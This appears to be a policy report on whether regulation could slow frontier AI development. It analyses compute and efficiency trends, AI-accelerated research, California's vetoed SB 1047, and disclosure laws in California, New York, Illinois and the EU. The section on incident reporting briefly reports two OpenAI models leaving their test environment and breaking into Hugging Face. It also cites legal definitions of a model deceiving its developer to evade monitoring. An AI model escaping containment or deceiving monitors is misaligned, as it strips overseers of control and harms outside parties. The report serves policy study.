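# Regulatory designs strong enough to slow frontier AI progress

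## What sets the pace of frontier AI, and what a rule must touch to slow it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The cutoff for "near" is partly a matter of judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any model no more than a year behind the best one, which is a large gap at the 2026 pace of progress.

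Governments can regulate frontier AI companies in many ways, some of which would not delay the next model. People disagree about whether delay is desirable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that there is too much uncertainty about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) to let AI improve itself without human oversight. Opponents of delay reply that it would postpone any benefits from the models, and that a country which holds back its own developers may hand the lead to a rival. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) accepts the point about rivals but argues that governments should keep the option of restraint open.

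### From raw text to released product

Work on a frontier model starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts it until it gets good at predicting what comes next. Engineers track this with the pre-training loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour led to good answers. Kaplan points out that the pre-training loss does not depend on this second stage, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they can do.

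Once a model works, the company's staff start using it to write code, run experiments and produce data for later models. The company releases it to the public only after that, if at all.

Developers also do a great deal of trial and error around these stages that customers never see. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts several activities as capabilities work: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering that data, training itself, and running models internally to support these tasks. In the paper's hypothetical company accounts, this work uses 64% of the computing and serving customers uses 19%, though real shares may differ. A rule that applies only to a single very large training run would not restrict the many small ones.

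### Compute and efficiency

Progress at the frontier depends on computing power, on how efficiently developers use it, and on research labour. The usual measure of computing power is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The figure of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, recurs in laws and proposals.

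Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiplying the two gives a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

with efficiency set at 1 in some base year. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a model in the base year and the same again a year later, by which time efficiency has risen sixfold. The second run is worth 6 × 10^26 FLOP of base-year computing, though the data centre did no more work.

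*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, which means it halves every four or five months. The exact number is uncertain, since the estimates that Barnett collects range from threefold to sixtyfold.

Some of the spread comes from what each study measures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model recipes brought 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, not quite a doubling each year. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many innovations help only at scale. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent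 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design that saves about a tenth in a small run might bring a fourfold gain in a run 100,000 times larger. Compute and efficiency are therefore not independent, and a law that kept training runs small would also keep some efficiency gains out of reach.

Training compute is harder to estimate because developers usually keep it secret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models was growing four to five times a year. Combined with sixfold yearly efficiency gains, that would mean effective compute growing 24 to 30 times a year. In December 2026 Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This gave outsiders a reason to doubt the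 estimate of compute growth. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the training total includes reinforcement learning. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, notes in the same thread that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he said compute remained an important foundation. According to the report, he concluded that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as at the size of single training runs.

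### AI as research labour

Research labour, which until recently meant people, now includes AI systems. The best-known measure of how much work they can take on comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

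The trend's doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A bigger worry is what the tasks leave out. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks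 that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

To find out whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance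 accounted for about 80% of it, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate that into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a good alternative explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Each company shows one such jump, so Anthropic's may be the same jump a year later. That would make the speed-up a one-time increase, but if METR is right about the cause, the speed-up could lead to further ones.

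That second possibility is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. The second step may be the weakest, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and even a large number of AI researchers would make little progress if they couldn't run experiments. Davidson reads METR's result as evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since extra labour has already produced a doubling, but thinks that a shortage of compute could still limit progress later.

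Much of the argument over regulation depends on that link. If compute is the scarce input, a rule that limits compute will slow research even when AI does the research. If it isn't, a rule has to cover how developers use their models internally.

### What makes a rule bind

A rule is binding if it makes developers reach a given capability later than they otherwise would. A law can be strict, expensive and unpopular without causing any such delay. For example, a duty to publish a safety plan takes up lawyers' and engineers' time but doesn't postpone the training run. A legal limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have restricted most of 2026's Claude models, and efficiency gains let developers reach greater capability within any fixed limit each year.

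The bluntest way to slow frontier AI is to forbid a step in its development, such as training above a certain size. The state can also delay a step or raise its cost. Raising the cost stops only companies that expect a slim profit or are short of cash. A well-funded company that expects a model to earn five times what it costs will pay a 20% levy and carry on.

The remaining way is to make the return on a training run uncertain. Suppose a run costs C, would earn R from customers if officials approve the release, and is worth V to the developer as an in-house research tool whatever the officials decide. If the chance of approval is p, the run makes sense as long as pR + V is greater than C. If R is five times C and V is zero, the developer gives up only when the chance of approval falls below one in five. V grows as AI takes over more of the research, and if it exceeds C, no threat to refuse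 release will stop the run.

Legislators and their advisers have proposed a range of instruments, which use these levers in different mixtures:

- A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report what they do but does not let the state refuse it.
- A release approval lets officials keep a finished model from the public until they are satisfied with it.
- A licence is official permission that a company or model must hold to operate or go on sale, and that the government can withdraw.
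- A training permit is official permission for one particular training run, which the developer must have before it starts.
- A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to help develop its successor.
- A compute ceiling is an amount of training compute that no one may lawfully exceed. (A compute threshold is milder: it marks the amount above which some legal duty applies.)
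- Liability makes developers pay for harm their models cause, and under strict liability they pay however careful they were.
- A tax on training compute charges developers for the computing that goes into their models.

How much a rule slows progress depends largely on which stage of development it applies to. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and the law bars its public release until April. From January, the company's researchers can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and they can start training its successor on schedule. The company loses three months of sales and some customer data, but the chips that would have served customers are free for research, so the successor might even come a little sooner. A delayed release does slow developers that need the sales to pay for their next data centre, and rivals that learn by studying released models.

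AI companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale. Whatever kept Anthropic from releasing the August model did not stop it from building the next two. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but the internal models rule that out.

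A waiting period covers a company's internal use of a model, which a release approval misses, but it would be hard to police. Barnett argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which are difficult to hide, while the finished model runs on a few. The model is also a file, about a terabyte for the leading openly available models, and no inspector can be sure that a company has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants restraint to come before training, while there is still a large building full of chips to inspect.

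## California's SB 1047 and its veto in 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed duties on AI developers starting before they trained a model. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to keep AI from causing catastrophes. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill did not cap compute or require a licence, so it would probably have delayed a careful developer very little. However, it would have given the state a way to stop a dangerous model, even one that a company used only in-house.

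### The models it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the finished model further on new data, would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

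An early version of the bill had only the compute threshold. Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold to reassure startups, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. That would have loosened the law over time, because computing gets cheaper. A training run that cost just over $100 million one year might cost half that a few years later and no longer be covered, whatever compute threshold the agency set.

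The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it, and any comparably grave harm. The definition excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

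### What could have held up a model

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write and publish a safety and security protocol. No official would have had to approve any of this. In the protocol, the developer would have had to describe how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It would also have had to explain how the tests addressed the possibility of the model helping to create another covered model in a dangerous way, which was an early acknowledgment of recursive self-improvement in legislation.

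A company could write the safety protocol SB 1047 required while its data centre was still being built, and several companies already had one. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it had applied its own policy to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to afford a covered model. The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy under their control. Building that capability is an engineering task, and the requirement exempted copies that outsiders had downloaded.

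The security duty might have taken longer to meet. The bill required protections appropriate to the risks, including attackers with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", and a court could have read that as requiring defences against foreign intelligence services. A developer without such defences would then have had to delay training until it built them.

The bigger potential delay came after training. If a model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred its developer from releasing it or using it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that wanted its new model to write code for the next one would have had to assess it and add safeguards first, and hold it back if the risk was still unreasonable. The final bill was stricter on this point than the June version, which covered only commercial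 and public use, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

However, the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and could have reported to the state attorney general up to 30 days after it started using the model. The bill set no waiting period, so a developer satisfied with its own tests would have been delayed only by the time those tests took.

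The bill's other duties could be met during development and would hardly have slowed it. The bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers could not stop employees or contractors from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. Operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. The bill set the threshold for a large cluster at 10^20 operations a second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about twelve days.

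SB 1047 would have penalized developers only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a company that had spent $200 million on that compute would have risked $20 million and then $60 million. Penalties of this size would have deterred few well-funded developers, though a catastrophe could also have made a developer liable for damages far above the penalty.

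The attorney general's power to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, mattered more for slowing AI development. It covered every duty in the bill and did not depend on harm having occurred. If a company had started a large training run without a protocol or a shutdown capability, the state could have halted it, but only by suing and convincing a judge. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that California judges grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

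### What the August amendments removed

The June version could have slowed developers considerably more. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill created no state licensing regime, but an auditor who can withhold a certificate has much the same power as a licensing office. The final text dropped the certificate and kept the yearly audit.

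The June version would also have required developers to identify, before training, specific tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. Anthropic objected that training runs may last several months and that nobody could list every test in advance. Read strictly, the requirement might have kept a developer from starting training until it knew how to test the finished model. The amendments of 15 August 2024 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and let developers record their specific tests before deployment instead of before training.

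The same amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed regulator that would have accredited auditors, charged fees and advised the attorney general on violations. They assigned three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency: adjusting the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve that work. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and civil penalties for violations that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat.

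Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. Its July letter proposed that the state leave the content of safety plans to companies and make them share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener told KQED that he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak, and he kept the injunctions. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain, and warned that an attorney general could overreach by seeking injunctions before any harm occurred. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Wald said the changes were more about optics than substance and did little for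 universities or open-source developers.

### Who voted and lobbied for what

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1. At the end of August, the amended version passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, so Senate opposition had grown even though the bill had become milder. Same-day releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different counts of 49–15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29–9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

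AI developers were divided over the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. Google and Meta also sent Wiener objections, and ThePrint reported Meta's warning that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Microsoft took no position but preferred a federal law. Two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's stance in a letter covered by DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, supported the bill.

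Investors opposed the bill through NVCA (2024), the trade association of American venture capitalists, which wrote before the amendments that it could stifle innovation and undermine the country's lead in AI. Eight trade and policy groups later asked for a veto, complaining in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that some of the mandates went beyond the European Union's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lends support to this complaint. It cites experts who said that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

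Among academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill. Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth" and thought California was a natural place to start.

The most detailed case against SB 1047 came from Democrats in Congress. Eight House members from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. In a follow-up letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the standards and tests the bill relied on were still too immature. They thought it would be better to control the physical materials needed to make weapons. They also worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that has to guard against what others do with its model has a reason to keep it closed, and they expected smaller firms and researchers to suffer if large developers closed their models.

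Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled and that small fine-tuning jobs were exempt. Those limits would have protected most people who build on open models, but not the company deciding whether to publish one, because it would still have had to take care over modified copies. Supporters could fairly say that care mattered most there, since an open release cannot be recalled. Lofgren and Eshoo had a stronger argument about the evidence, because nobody in 2024 had a reliable way to measure whether a model posed an "unreasonable" risk. The bill would have left that judgment to developers, auditors and eventually judges.

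Wiener told LAist that he agreed Congress should regulate AI safety and that he probably would not have written the bill if it had, but that Congress was paralysed.

### The polls

Both sides commissioned polls, with very different results. Before asking for an opinion, the Chamber of Commerce's *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) told voters that the bill would create an agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that such rules might drive companies and jobs out of the state. The American Prospect reported that 46% were opposed, and that Wiener called the question the most manipulative he had ever seen. Fines of tens of millions of dollars were possible, but only for companies running $100 million training runs, which are unlikely to be small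 startups.

The *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides and found 59% in support of the bill and 20% opposed. Republicans favoured it by 44% to 33%. The institute's later polls found 65% and then 70% support. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a national poll and reported 80% support in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

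AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* probably has the most trustworthy result, because an economist who opposed the bill helped write the questions. More than six in ten voters supported the bill. Most of them had presumably never heard of it before the pollster described it, so a governor could expect few to remember a veto at the next election.

### Newsom's reasons

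Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but did not accept the argument that AI safety should be left to the federal government. He wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Later developments partly support this objection. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would have taken about 3 × 10^24 two years later. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the bill. According to CSIS, Epoch AI listed only three models above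 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI.

A threshold that becomes outdated isn't necessarily arbitrary. Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will buy and what it will pay, but nobody can measure the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet. Duties that start before training therefore need a proxy for risk, and in 2024 size was a reasonable one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The agency could also have lowered that threshold starting in 2027. The cost threshold was weaker, because no regulator could lower it to cover a model that was cheap to train but turned out to be dangerous.

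Newsom's complaint was also an argument for a broader law, but he did not ask for one. The threshold cannot have been an insurmountable objection, because a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

In his veto message, Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Those criteria suit harms such as a biased hiring tool but fit SB 1047 poorly, because a general chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all its users want it for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. Newsom was right that the bill applied the same rules to every covered model, however mundane its use, but a developer would have written one protocol for each model, not one for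 each use.

Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but did not say what finding would have been enough. The concern was reasonable, since Anthropic had admitted that its own safety policy was full of ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. The amended bill partly allowed for such uncertainty by letting companies write their own protocols. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had raised none of this while there was still time to change the text.

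### Whether developers would have left

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not predict that they would leave. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. OpenAI quoted her warning in its own letter and predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, but it gave no figures. Because the bill was vetoed, that prediction cannot be tested.

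Leaving California might not have done much to help a developer avoid SB 1047. The bill defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention where its offices were, so a firm that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would still have faced possible enforcement by California's attorney general. The firm might have persuaded a court that California had no authority over a training run in Texas, but to be safe it would also have had to stop selling to Californians.

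Wiener said that opponents had also predicted companies would leave California over the privacy and net neutrality laws it adopted in 2018, and that this had not happened. This is a fair answer for a bill that mostly required paperwork and testing, but it is less convincing for a law that held developers back. A company facing six months of delay on every model would have far more reason to move than one that had to hire an auditor.

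### One governor and the wider question

California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. SB 1047's final vote in the Senate, 30 of 40, met that threshold, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly fell six short. Governor Newsom's decision therefore stopped a bill that had clear majority support among legislators and apparently among voters, and a different governor might have signed it. Newsom had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto, so he did not oppose AI legislation in general.

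The veto is weak evidence that binding rules cannot pass, partly because SB 1047 would not have bound most developers most of the time. The campaign over the bill is more discouraging for stronger proposals than the veto itself. Wiener gave up the new regulator and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred. In return, one large developer moved from conditional opposition to lukewarm approval, while OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed. They would have had much more to oppose in a bill with a waiting period or compute ceiling.

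Legislators elsewhere seem to have learned from the veto of SB 1047. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while milder ones that were closer to what companies already did became law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York required developers to be able to shut a model down.

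## Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on developers but also gives officials some power over the models themselves.

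SB 53 grew out of an expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions of the earlier bill that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, shutdown capability and penalties tied to the cost of computing. Legislators then weakened SB 53 further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of in-house models confidential. In July 2025 they added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they later deleted it, according to CSIS.

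### What each law requires

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This is narrower than the term's usual meaning in discussions of this subject. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

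Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they protect it from theft and how they manage the risks of using it in-house. The framework covers catastrophic risks, meaning those of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

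New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's text almost word for word in many places, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules.

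Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and the company publishes a redacted copy.

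The EU's main duties for advanced models start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. When CSIS checked Epoch AI's list in May 2026, about fifteen models fell between the two thresholds. The EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Developers of the covered models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to outside evaluations, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

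| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
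| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models at 10^25 operations, or designated by the AI Office | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

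### Why the state laws do not slow development

In all three states, the developer writes its own safety rules. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't specify where those thresholds should be, which tests to run or when to stop, so a framework with a lax threshold is still lawful.

Under SB 53, California can punish a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, but it cannot block a model based on its risk assessment. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's broad power to seek injunctions and provides for them only to protect whistleblowers.

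The paperwork doesn't delay a release either. Developers must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, and the document they usually publish with a new model satisfies this requirement if it contains the required information. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers can train models and use them internally without waiting for any of this paperwork. Some advanced models may not be covered at all, since Kaplan put the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

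New York and Illinois have one provision that looks more like a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. "Develop" would cover training. But the statement mostly asks for the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that never files would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its share of the agency's costs.

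The other fines are small too. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. The attorney general could seek penalties for several violations, but even fifty maximum fines would total only 0.1% of that company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same reporting duties, but the penalties in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* apply only to large ones.

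European fines are much larger. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. A fine that large is enough to make a company take the required testing seriously, which could somewhat slow a developer that would otherwise have tested less. The developer still wouldn't have to wait for an official to approve the results.

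### Can a company be held to its own framework?

Before California's SB 53, a developer that broke its own safety policy mainly risked bad publicity. Now a large developer can be fined for it. For example, if a company's framework says it will not let a new model run experiments unsupervised until it has better monitoring, the attorney general can sue if the company does so without that monitoring. Such a commitment could slow a company's research, including internal work that release approval rules don't cover.

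However, SB 53 lets a company change its promises, provided it publishes the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer whose next model is about to cross one of its own thresholds could raise the threshold, publish an explanation and carry on. Its staff or customers might criticize it, but the state could not enforce the old version. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a specific promise is easier to break.

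Illinois's audits should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its promises. But the auditor only has to check whether the company followed the rules, including its own, not whether those rules were good enough. A draft federal bill would also have auditors assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Will incident reports lead to stronger laws?

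Disclosure could slow AI indirectly if reports of serious incidents persuaded legislators to pass stricter laws. But the state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

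In a case from July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Under the state definitions, companies need not report a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage, unless the deception clause applies. The state laws don't require companies to report most near misses, though these are useful evidence for legislators.

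The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California will publish anonymized summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Officials can pass the reports to other parts of government, so an alarming report could still reach people with the power to act. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them.

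So far, legislators have made the laws stricter without waiting for this evidence. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits, both before California's first summary was due. The federal draft would add licensed auditors and let attorneys general seek injunctions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That makes the laws easier for Congress to copy, but copying them unchanged would not give it a way to hold back a model.

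### Does the EU have a veto?

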